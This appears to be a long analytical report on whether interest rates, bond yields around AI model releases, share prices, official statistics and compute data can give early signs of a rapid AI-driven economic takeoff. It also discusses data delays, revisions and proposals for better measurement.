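People who expect to be much richer, or to die soon, have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. Uncertainty lowers interest rates, because people save more in case things go badly. The term γ measures how strongly people want to smooth their spending over time, and economists usually set it between 0.5 and 5. The table assumes impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction and no uncertainty.

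| γ | Real rate if growth is 2% | Real rate if growth is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 5% | 21% |

A 3% yearly risk of extinction would add three percentage points to any of these rates. If growth also varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 points, the bottom right figure would fall from 21% to 19%.

Investors would not be certain of a takeoff, though, and this makes a large difference. Suppose they give it a probability p within T years. A dollar paid in year T is worth little to people who have become enormously rich, and nothing if everyone is dead. At worst, then, the possibility of a takeoff removes a fraction p of the bond's value, so

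rise in the yearly interest rate ≤ −ln(1 − p)/T

For a 30-year bond, a 10% probability raises the rate by at most 0.35 percentage points, a 50% probability by 2.3 and a 90% probability by 7.7. Long-term rates would therefore give a clear signal only once investors were fairly confident.

### The case that a takeoff should raise rates

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to ask whether investors expected AI to transform the world soon. The American 30-year real interest rate was then only 1.6%. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

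*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), by the same economists, defines a transformation as growth above 30% a year or human extinction. With γ at 1, growth of 30% implies a real interest rate of 31%. The economists watch interest rates mainly because the prospect of either a safe or a catastrophic takeoff should raise them, so an observer doesn't need to know which one investors expect.

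The prediction holds in several standard models, including ones in which households cannot borrow freely. But it depends on an extra dollar being worth less to people as they get richer. If people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. New products can also keep money valuable. Someone who expects AI to produce an expensive treatment for ageing has a reason to save for it now, however fast incomes are growing. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing".

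Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real rates with professional forecasts of growth in up to 89 countries. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, one extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In the larger sample, where they had to subtract forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields, the figure was only 0.2. Comparing changes over time gave an average of about 0.5, which implies that growth of 10% instead of 2% would raise real rates by about four points.

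That extrapolation goes far beyond the data. To limit noise, the economists removed cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, and a takeoff would change it by many times that. Expected growth also explained no more than about a quarter of the variation in real rates, and only 1% in the larger sample. The evidence on extinction is even less direct. A new AIDS treatment in Malawi led people to save more because they expected to live longer, but they were responding to a change in their own risk of death, not in the risk that everyone would die.

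The economists have since retitled the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) cites its June 2026 version for the finding that real rates across countries rise with both realised and expected growth.

By March 2026, the US 30-year real interest rate had reached 2.75%. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called this the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He thinks such rates rule out any strong expectation of 30% growth soon, but that an expected rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect.

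A rate of 2.75% is still compatible with investors seeing a substantial minority chance of a takeoff. If they had ruled one out in 2022 and nothing else had changed since, the 1.15-point rise would imply that they now gave it a probability of at least 29% within 30 years. Other things did change, so this figure is not an estimate of what investors believe.

AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting a takeoff. Halperin points out that technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, with Meta raising about $27 billion in a single bond sale, and that this borrowing is probably already pushing rates up.

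### Bond yields when new models appear

A more direct test is how bonds react to news about AI. The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields, the yearly returns from holding a bond to the end of its term, fell around these dates. The average fall exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole cause.

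Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate good news from bad. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved closer.

Many other things moved bond markets in these years, so the economists tested whether chance could explain the pattern. One test reassigned the releases 5,000 times to random dates within the same year. Another kept the dates in sequence but shifted the bond data backwards and forwards, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

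| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted data | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved closer | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved closer | Shifted data | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved away | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The result is fairly strong in the shorter window and weaker in the longer one. No single release accounts for it, but leaving out certain sets of two or three releases makes it statistically insignificant. The shifted-data test also could not include releases after early July 2025.

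The size of the effect is harder to believe. With γ at 2, the interest rate formula implies that the average fall in rates reflects a drop of either 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth or 0.098 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. Over 30 releases, the drop in expected growth would total 1.47 points, which is most of the growth that people in rich countries normally expect. The drop in probability would total 2.93 points, so investors must have started with a yearly probability of at least 2.93%, which alone exceeds the 30-year real rate at the end of 2022.

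*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) finds a much smaller total fall. It studies the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Over the first half of the decade, this rate's movements in three-day windows around AI news add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Such short windows miss most of the decline that Andrews and Farboodi measure, because it begins 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Both studies find that AI news lowered rates, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument predicts a rise if the news made a takeoff seem closer.

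### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Yields fell most when forecasters thought powerful AI had come closer, so disappointment about AI, the simplest explanation, fits poorly. Investors could still have lowered their forecasts of consumption if they thought capable AI would leave most people poorer.

Greater uncertainty would also lower yields, since it makes people save more. Andrews and Farboodi estimate this effect separately by comparing bonds of different maturities, and find that it contributes very little. Their estimate relies on a simple model in which everyone can insure against every risk.

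Yields would also fall if investors thought it less likely that humanity would go extinct or become so rich that money hardly matters. But ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would both be worthless in either case, so a change in the probability of either outcome should move both prices in the same proportion. The prices of long-term ordinary bonds rose relative to those of inflation-protected ones, so such a change cannot be the only cause of the fall in yields.

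*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that investors expect AI to improve public finances, which makes government bonds safer. The Breakdown, a financial newsletter, reports Lustig's calculation, based on official American projections, that government spending rises by only eight cents for each extra dollar of revenue that growth brings in. If AI added half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth, revenue would reach 20.1% of GDP by 2055 and spending would fall to 18.9%.

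Under this account, yields can fall while expected growth rises. However, the gain to the government would be smaller if faster growth also raised the interest it pays on its debt. Andrews and Farboodi looked for direct evidence in the price of insurance against an American default and found no consistent change around the releases. They also mention the economist Ricardo Caballero's suggestion that gains from AI go mostly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and so increase demand for safe bonds.

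A further finding makes all of these explanations harder to apply. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the earlier version of the study to 24 closed models and 23 open (freely downloadable) ones. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Across all 47 models, the net change was close to zero.

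Yields did not move in the same direction around open and closed model releases, which suggests that they reflect more than how soon investors expect powerful AI. Björkegren found that neither a model's performance nor its distance from the best available model explained the difference, and that it did not matter whether an open model came from China. Investors may expect closed models to concentrate profits in a few companies and open ones to spread the gains, or they may expect firms to borrow more to install open models. The release dates could also coincide with unrelated news, and in some tests the rise in yields around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

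### Two models with opposite predictions

The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models of what happens when people expect AI to take over most human work. In the first, described in The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%. In the second, the safe rate falls to near zero even though economic growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

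In both models, people want to save more because they expect wages to lose their value, but the models differ in what savers can buy. In the first model, anyone can buy capital, and those who own more of it will receive more of the income from AI. Suppose a machine earns 3% a year in rent and also gives its owner a claim on future AI income worth 9% of the machine's price. Nobody would lend money for less than 12%, because they could buy the machine instead.

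In the second model, many workers have no access to shares or other risky investments. They can protect themselves only by buying safe assets, and their demand drives the safe rate down. The growth rate in the interest rate formula is then that of these workers' spending. If they expect their spending to shrink by 1% a year, impatience of 1% and γ of 1 give a real rate of zero, compared with 12% if the formula used the economy's 11% growth. The equity premium, the extra return that investors require for holding shares, rises from 6% to over 20%.

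Maresca regards the two results as the extremes of what theory allows. Real economies lie between them, since many workers own shares through pension funds but few own enough to replace their wages. The economist Scott Sumner doubts the assumptions about income distribution in models where AI lowers rates. Data on household saving could help to test the two models. A rush into shares would be evidence for the first, and a rush into bank deposits and government bonds would be evidence for the second.

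### What AI share prices can show

A high share price means investors will pay a lot for a company's future profits. Share prices are therefore useful for tracking how easily AI companies can raise money for compute. They are much harder to interpret than bonds as a forecast of takeoff.

One problem is that faster growth raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. If profits grow in line with the economy and investors require no extra return for risk, a share in the whole market costs

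price ÷ yearly profit = 1/(r − g) = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g)

With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, growth of 2% gives a price of 33 times profits, while growth of 10% gives a price of only 9 times profits. If γ is below 1, faster growth raises the price instead. AI companies could do better than the whole market because their profits might grow much faster than the economy, at least for a time.

They might also fail to keep those profits. Chow and colleagues note that a government might seize a company that had developed transformative AI, or the company might have promised to give away its largest gains. The winning company may be privately held, as OpenAI still is. A risk of extinction lowers share prices while raising interest rates, so a safe takeoff and a catastrophic one would push share prices in different directions.

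Share prices can also be high because investors want insurance. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), the economist Andrew Chen argues that people buy AI shares partly to protect themselves against losing their livelihood to AI. Suppose a share will be worth $200 if AI takes over most work and $50 if it does not, with equal odds. Its average value is $125. But an investor who would lose their job in the first case, and would then value each dollar twice as much, would pay $150. Estimating the odds from that price without allowing for the insurance would give a 67% chance that AI takes over most work, instead of 50%.

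Share prices can fall because investors fear that AI will work too well, as well as because they fear it will disappoint. In February 2026 a widely read essay described a scenario in which AI replaced office workers so quickly that consumer spending collapsed. The interviewer in the Mercatus Center podcast noted that the stock market fell at about the same time, and some observers blamed the essay.

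In the autumn, investors feared the reverse. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the December 24/7 Wall St. report *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Prices fell again on 4 December.

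Share prices can fall that much without a large change in investors' beliefs about AI. If investors require a return four percentage points above the long-run growth of profits, a share costs 25 times yearly profits. Raising that gap to 5.3 points cuts the price by about a quarter. Investors could have lowered their growth forecasts by 1.3 points, or kept their forecasts and demanded 1.3 points more return for the risk.

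Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the sell-off to worries about financing, about returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' election victory would slow the building of data centres. Only the worry about returns concerns how valuable AI will be, and it is about profits, which competition could destroy while the technology kept improving. The sell-off is therefore good evidence that money for data centres was becoming more expensive, but weak evidence about the pace of AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in Nvidia's shares around major model releases, so even direct news about capability may be hard to see in share prices.

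### How much weight a rise in real rates deserves

The yield on an ordinary government bond has several parts:

yield ≈ real rate + expected inflation + payment for risk − premium for safety

24/7 Wall St.'s *Debt Spirals vs. AI Factories* (2026) gives the 30-year US Treasury yield as 5.11% on 21 May 2026. The real rate was around 2.75%, so nearly half of that yield was compensation for inflation. Inflation-protected bonds are therefore a better measure of real rates, but their yields still include payment for the risk that real rates will change and for the difficulty of selling the bonds quickly.

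Real yields also depend on trust in the government. The American deficit is almost $2 trillion a year, according to a speaker in CFR's *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, and investors may demand higher yields to buy so much new debt. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) argues that government bonds now lose value on bad news about public finances and that investors pay less than they used to for the bonds' safety. If that safety premium shrank by half a percentage point, measured real yields would rise by the same amount with no change in expected growth.

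The rise in interest rates so far is small enough that causes other than AI could explain it. Estimates of the American natural rate have increased by about one point since 2020. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, calculates that more government borrowing and a retreat from global trade and investment could each add about half a point. Christensen and Rudebusch attribute only about a fifth of the increase to news about public finances and none to news about monetary policy, which leaves much of it unexplained. But an unexplained rise is not evidence that AI is the cause, particularly since rates fell around AI news. The mild grade that Stanford's tracker gives the ten-year real rate should therefore count for very little.

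A rise of three percentage points or more in the 30-year real rate within a year or two would deserve much more weight. If the prospect of a takeoff or extinction were the only cause, investors would have to think one or the other at least 59% likely. In that case, real rates should also rise in countries with little public debt, such as Sweden, while the cost of insuring against government default should stay flat.

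The rates on bonds of different lengths could suggest when investors expected the change. If the 10-year real rate were 2% and the 20-year rate 4%, investors would be demanding about 6% a year for the second decade. Such a sharp rise would be more typical of an expected takeoff than of a slow build-up of debt.

Steady or falling interest rates are weak evidence against a takeoff. They mean that most investors probably don't confidently expect explosive growth that would benefit buyers of government bonds. But rates could also hold steady or fall during a takeoff if investors thought one was unlikely, or if it frightened workers into saving more.

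## Getting the data in time

Asset prices immediately reflect what investors expect, but data on what has already happened takes longer to arrive, because companies must close their books and statisticians must survey thousands of firms. The first published figure is often wrong. These delays would hardly matter if the change took decades, but some forecasts predict a burst of AI progress lasting only three to twelve months.

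### How late each series is

The table gives typical delays for American data. The revision figures for GDP and productivity show the average size of changes to the annualised quarterly growth rate, whether up or down.

| Series | Frequency | Delay after the period ends | Typical revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rents | Daily or weekly | Days | Little, but the mix of chips and sellers changes |
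| Private counts of job postings | Daily | Days | Little |
| Payroll employment | Monthly | About a week | Two monthly revisions and a yearly one, most recently 79,000 jobs |
| Official job openings | Monthly | About a month | One monthly revision and a yearly one |
| Company accounts | Quarterly | Four to six weeks | Rare |
| GDP | Quarterly | 30 days | 0.5 points within two months, 1.2 points in the long run |
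| Labour productivity | Quarterly | Five to six weeks | 0.9 points within three months, 1.6 points after five years |
| Employment and wages by county | Quarterly | Five months | Small |
| Total factor productivity and capital input | Yearly | Eleven weeks | 0.2 points for 2024 |
| Industry accounts and capital stock | Yearly | About nine months | Further changes at each yearly and five-yearly update |

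The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes three estimates of American GDP for each quarter, 30, 60 and 90 days after the quarter ends. BEA (2026) found that estimated growth changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points between the first and third estimates from 2000 to 2024, and that these changes have more than halved in size since the early 2010s. Later updates add tax records, the five-yearly economic census and new definitions. BEA (2023) put the average change from the first estimate to the latest one at 1.2 points. It also found that the quarterly estimates get the direction of GDP right 95% of the time, which is more useful for spotting a recession than a takeoff, where the direction is not in doubt.

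Productivity figures are revised more than GDP figures because they leave out government, whose output statisticians rarely revise much, and because they contain errors in hours worked as well as in output. *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) follows each quarter from 2000 to 2015 through five years of revisions. Most of the later revisions come from new methods and definitions, so a figure may still change years after the quarter has ended.

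Recent revisions to productivity growth show how confusing early figures can be. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. Less than three weeks later the figure was 1.8%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), and it is now 1.6%. For the first quarter of 2026, Quartz (2026) reported a cut from 0.8% to 0.3%, but the bureau has since restored the 0.8% figure.

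Yearly averages can also be revised sharply. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of productivity growth at non-financial corporations in 2024 from 4.3%, which would have looked like a boom, to 2.6%. In the same release it cut its estimate of growth in hourly pay for the second quarter of 2025 from an annual rate of 4.3% to 1.1%. On its own, an error that size shifts labour's share of income by about 0.4 percentage points, nearly as much as capital's share rose in a whole year in Nordhaus's data.

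Payroll data are quicker and usually more accurate. They come from a monthly survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics checks the survey once a year against a nearly complete count of jobs. American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* reports that the survey overcounted employment by 79,000 in the year to March 2026, about 0.05% of all jobs. The errors found in the two previous annual checks were much larger.

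All of these delays apply only when the government is open. The bureau had planned to publish productivity figures for the third quarter of 2025 on 6 November, but a shutdown delayed them nine weeks, to 8 January.

### If growth sped up in January

Suppose that productivity grows 2% a year until the end of 2026, and the annual rate then rises by half a percentage point every month. The rate is 2.5% in January 2027 and 8% in December. Hours worked stay the same, so output grows as fast as productivity.

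The published quarterly rate would lag behind, even with perfect data. It compares the average level of output in one quarter with the average in the quarter before, so it mixes growth from five different months:

quarterly rate ≈ (g₁ + 2g₂ + 3g₃ + 2g₄ + g₅)/9

Here g₃ is the growth rate in the first month of the quarter, g₁ and g₂ are the rates in the two months before it, and g₄ and g₅ are the rates in the two months after it. For the first quarter of 2027 this gives (2 + 4 + 7.5 + 6 + 3.5)/9, or 2.6%, although growth has reached 3.5% by March. The figures for the next three quarters are 4.0%, 5.5% and 7.0%.

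The first three of these figures would look ordinary, since productivity grew at a 5.2% rate in the third quarter of 2025 and no takeoff followed. Only the 7.0% figure would clearly stand out, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish it in early February 2028. Growth that month would be 9%, the threshold suggested earlier for a change of pace in the whole economy.

The table applies the usual release dates to the other series. The last column is a judgement because it depends on how noisy each series is.

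| Series | First figure that covers January 2027 | First figure likely to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rents | January 2027 | March or April 2027 |
| Job postings | January 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| Payroll employment | Early February 2027 | Possibly never |
| AI companies' accounts | Late April to mid-May 2027 | Late July to mid-August 2027 |
| GDP | End of April 2027 | End of January 2028 |
| Labour productivity | Early May 2027 | Early February 2028 |
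| Total factor productivity | March 2028 | March 2028 or later |
| Industry accounts and capital stock | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2028 or later |

Chip rents would need a couple of months of data, because hoarding can push them up for a few weeks. Job postings would need comparing with those from earlier Januaries, because many firms start recruiting in January. Payroll employment might not change, because in this example people work the same hours and produce more. Its first reading would also come out with the final yearly revision, which changes the baseline.

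Yearly figures would obscure the change further. Average productivity in 2027 would be only 3.3% higher than in 2026, which would look like the boom of the late 1990s, because most of the acceleration would come too late in the year to raise the average much. Industry-level figures would take even longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics released 2025 productivity figures for selected service industries on 26 August 2026, according to its *Revisions to Productivity and Costs for Detailed Industries* (2026).

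AI companies can change a great deal during such delays. Most of Anthropic's shift to automated research happened between March and August 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics scheduled the release of its April-to-June county data on employment and wages for 2 December.

### Why official categories scatter AI

Even if the data were published faster, AI would be hard to find in it, because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. Statistical agencies sort businesses by their main activity, so a cloud company's AI business counts as data processing, a model developer's as software publishing and a consultancy's as professional services. A bank that builds its own AI system is still classified under banking. Korinek and McKelvey find AI spending spread over dozens of industry categories. Looking at narrower industries helps only a little. BEA (2024) warns that estimates for them depend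 more heavily on the source data.

The accounts also treat rented AI differently from AI that a firm owns. A retailer might have $100 million left after paying its suppliers and spend $70 million of it on wages. If it owns its AI system, the remaining $30 million is capital income, or 30% of the total. If it instead pays a cloud company $10 million a year for the same service, that payment counts as a current cost. The retailer's contribution to GDP falls to $90 million and its capital share to 22%, though it uses the same amount of AI and as many workers.

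The $10 million reappears in the cloud company's income, so the national total hardly changes. But Bontadini and colleagues point out that AI then appears confined to the technology industry even as other industries adopt it. Some of the payment may also build something lasting, such as a model adapted to the firm's own records. The accounts should treat that part as investment, and they understate GDP when they don't.

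The international rules for national accounts changed in 2025 to cover part of this. A long contract for dedicated cloud hardware can now count as the customer's investment if the customer bears the risk, and so can a software licence of a year or more. The new rules don't cover pay-per-use access, which is how most firms buy AI. It is also hard to tell where a cloud service is produced, because cloud companies move work between data centres from one moment to the next.

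Free services show up even less in the data. If a company gives away a chatbot, revenue-based measures don't count it, however useful people find it. Korinek and McKelvey partly avoid this problem by estimating output from computing power, which free answers use just as paid ones do.

The most serious gap in the data for anyone looking for a takeoff is AI use inside AI companies. National accounts value a company's own research at cost, as they do software it writes for itself. If AI agents doubled the research a company got from the same chips and staff, its recorded investment would not change.

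### Faster sources and their biases

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the quickest official survey of AI use. Every two weeks it asks a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI. Unlike company data, the survey is representative, but it mostly measures how many firms use AI, not how much they use it. A firm that writes one advertisement with a chatbot and a firm that has automated half its office work both answer yes. Managers may also not know what AI tools their staff use.

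A change in the survey's wording can also look like a surge in AI use. The survey at first asked about AI used to produce goods or services, and in late 2025 it began to ask about AI used in any business function. Measured use jumped from roughly 10% of firms to more than 15%, mostly because of the new question.

Payroll-based trackers, such as the one Stanford runs with ADP, come out every month. ADP's data over-represents large firms, and a tracker that follows a fixed set of firms leaves out new ones. If AI mainly helped small start-ups take business from established companies, such a tracker would record the job losses but not the hiring.

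Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on how people use their products. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, sorts conversations with its Claude models by the kind of work involved. OpenAI's largest study, from September 2025, covered about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations and found that roughly 70% were unrelated to work. The study left out business accounts, so it is a poor measure of how firms use AI.

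No outsider can match this detail, but each report covers only one company's customers. If programmers switch from Claude to a rival, coding will fall as a share of Claude's use even if programmers overall are using more AI. The companies also choose what to publish and when, and they have commercial reasons to make their products look useful. Neither series covers the work that AI does on the companies' own research, which matters most for a takeoff.

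Epoch AI's databases of chips, data centres and company finances cover the whole industry and are free to use, but estimates from such indirect evidence can differ widely. Korinek and McKelvey estimate, using a method based on electricity, that American spending on AI compute grew by 145% in 2024. Their check based on chip sales gives growth of 291% worldwide. They attribute the difference to geography and regard the two methods as largely independent, but both use Epoch AI's data, so some errors could affect both.

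### Proposals for better statistics

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) recommends watching research spending on AI and the output of AI firms as early signs, but neither has a timely official data series.

Korinek and McKelvey propose a satellite account for AI, a separate set of tables that would gather AI spending, computing power and output from every industry without changing headline GDP. BEA has produced a similar account for the digital economy. The strongest argument for an AI account is that a finance ministry that wanted to tax AI because wages were shrinking could not work out from official statistics how much the tax would raise.

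In 2026 this is still mainly a proposal, although BEA economists have published early estimates of AI's effects on industries. The new international rules recommend showing AI separately within software, but most countries don't plan to adopt them until about 2029 or 2030. Earlier reforms took longer. Korinek and McKelvey note that counting research as investment took decades to go from first proposals to adoption.

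The main bill on jobs is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they laid off and how many vacancies they left unfilled because of AI. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

Including vacancies is sensible, since the losses among young workers came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. But employers often can't tell whether AI, weak demand or high interest rates caused a cut, and they may not want to say. New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in 2025, and hardly any employers ticked the box in the first year. Reports of total hiring by occupation would be more reliable, because employers wouldn't have to give reasons.

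Europe has gone furthest in requiring developers to disclose compute. The EU's AI Act requires them to document the computing power they use to train general-purpose models and to notify the European Commission of the largest ones. Only regulators receive the documents, which cover the training of particular models and don't show how a company divides its chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed requiring regular reports on large training runs and computing clusters in 2024, but the proposal rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

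Cost is a fair reason not to run new surveys of every employer, especially small ones, but a weak reason not to ask a handful of AI companies for figures they already keep.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Statistical agencies normally protect firms by publishing only totals, but this works badly with so few companies. If an agency reported that three developers use a total of ten gigawatts for research computing, a developer that uses four would know that its two rivals use six. An agency would usually withhold such a total, but it could publish a growth rate for the whole group, rounded and a month or two late. Rivals would learn much less from this, and an acceleration would still be visible.

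Official statistics would still depend on what AI companies choose to report. Stock market filings are more trustworthy than blog posts because misleading investors is illegal, and Anthropic has shown in one such filing how it divides compute between research and customers. Regulators could therefore ask every developer to report that split in its quarterly accounts, with common definitions and an outside audit.

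The most useful missing data is a monthly breakdown of how the largest AI companies divide their compute among four uses: serving customers, training models for release, running experiments, and running AI agents that do research. If the share used by research agents rose from 5% to 40% within six months while software efficiency improved faster than before, that would be direct evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, perhaps a year before anything unusual appeared in GDP. The companies could produce the figures within days, since they already decide which jobs run on which chips.

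## Reading the signs together

An observer can learn more from which signs have moved, and in what order, than from the size of any one change.

### The expected order

In the table, timing is relative to AI capability, and the last column rates confidence in that timing. The ratings are judgements based mostly on theory. "Either" marks signs that a takeoff could push up or down.

| Sign | Timing | Direction in a takeoff | Reason for the timing | Confidence |
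|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Leading | Either | Investors pay for future profits, but also react to risk and interest rates | Low |
| Long-term real interest rates | Leading | Either | Expected growth discourages saving, but fear of losing work encourages it | Low |
| Requests for grid connections | Leading | Up | Builders apply years ahead, often for projects that never happen | Medium |
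| Data centre orders and capital spending | Leading | Up | Orders become compute a year or two later, though a software takeoff could skip this step | Medium |
| Research's share of compute | Leading | Up | Companies move chips to research before they have the better model | Medium |
| Chip rents | Leading or lagging | Up | Research demand comes before a better model, customer demand after it | Low |
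| Data centre electricity use | Coincident | Up | Chips draw power while they train and run models | Medium |
| AI agents' share of research work | Coincident | Up | Companies use a new model themselves first | High |
| Hiring and pay of AI researchers | Coincident | Either | Demand may boom while people are the bottleneck, then freeze | Low |
| Wages' share of research spending | Coincident | Down | Money moves from people to compute | Medium |
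| AI companies' revenue | Lagging | Either | Sales follow release, but a company may hold back models or chips | Medium |
| Price of AI at fixed performance | Lagging | Either | Faster research speeds up the fall, while demand from the whole economy could stop it | Medium |
| Freelance prices and hours | Lagging | Down | Clients reconsider before each short job | Medium |
| Employment in exposed occupations | Lagging | Down | Employers slow hiring before they cut staff or pay | Medium |
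| Labour and total factor productivity | Lagging | Up, perhaps after a dip | Firms have to reorganise first | High |
| Capital's share of income, and information capital's share of all capital | Lagging | Up | Machines have to replace workers first | Medium |
| Ratio of capital to output | Lagging | Either | Machines may multiply before they can do without workers | Low |
| Total output | Lagging | Up | Scarce human tasks hold it back longest | High |

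The most useful signs come from inside AI companies, where the expected direction is clearer than for asset prices but few figures are public.

### The change of pace in February 2026

Data from OpenAI allow a first test of this order. The company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published its record of pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text before any later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads a text and assigns a probability, pᵢ, to each word fragment that actually comes next. Over N fragments,

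loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct fragment a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A model with a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 47%, has since begun to produce new results in mathematics.

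*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to data from 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The break may be partly an effect of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small and that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to guess, so such a change in 2024 could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look steeper. Mowshowitz still doubts that measurement explains the whole break.

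The recent speedup could also be a catch-up. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused compute. If so, the long-run average is a better guide to future progress. That average, measured from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, is a drop in loss of about 0.04 a year, only twice the earlier trend. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. At METR's new pace, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost a year and a half at the long-run average.

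Loss also misses a large part of capability. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that capability among freely downloadable models with the same loss still rises 52% as fast as it does among the best freely downloadable models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%.

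Composite test scores do not show OpenAI's break. METR suggested as a hypothesis on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output when working on a problem, which could explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). February 2026 is therefore a good date for a change in OpenAI's pretraining, but a less certain one for a change in what AI can do.

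### Did the signs move in the expected order?

The table compares changes in the economic series with that date.

| Series | Change of pace | Compared with February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by five large American firms | Growth rose from 51% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and probably over 80% in 2026 | A year or more earlier |
| One-year rent for an H100 chip | Began rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 | About four months earlier |
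| Anthropic's revenue | Quarterly growth rose from about 45% to over 100% in the first quarter of 2026 | About the same time |
| OpenAI's revenue | Quarterly growth rose from 18% to 49% in the third quarter of 2026 | At least five months later |
| Price of AI at fixed performance | No clear break by late 2026 | No response yet |
| American labour productivity | Yearly growth fell from 2.9% to 2.1% between the first and third quarters of 2026 | No response yet |

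Investment rose first, then rents, then OpenAI's revenue, as theory predicts. The loss data come from OpenAI, which is the only reason Anthropic's revenue seems to have risen too early. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's own benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since that month as before. Anthropic's sales growth sped up in the following quarter. At both companies, revenue therefore followed capability by roughly three to five months. This suggests that capability gains helped raise revenue, although OpenAI had also cut its prices and won customers from Anthropic.

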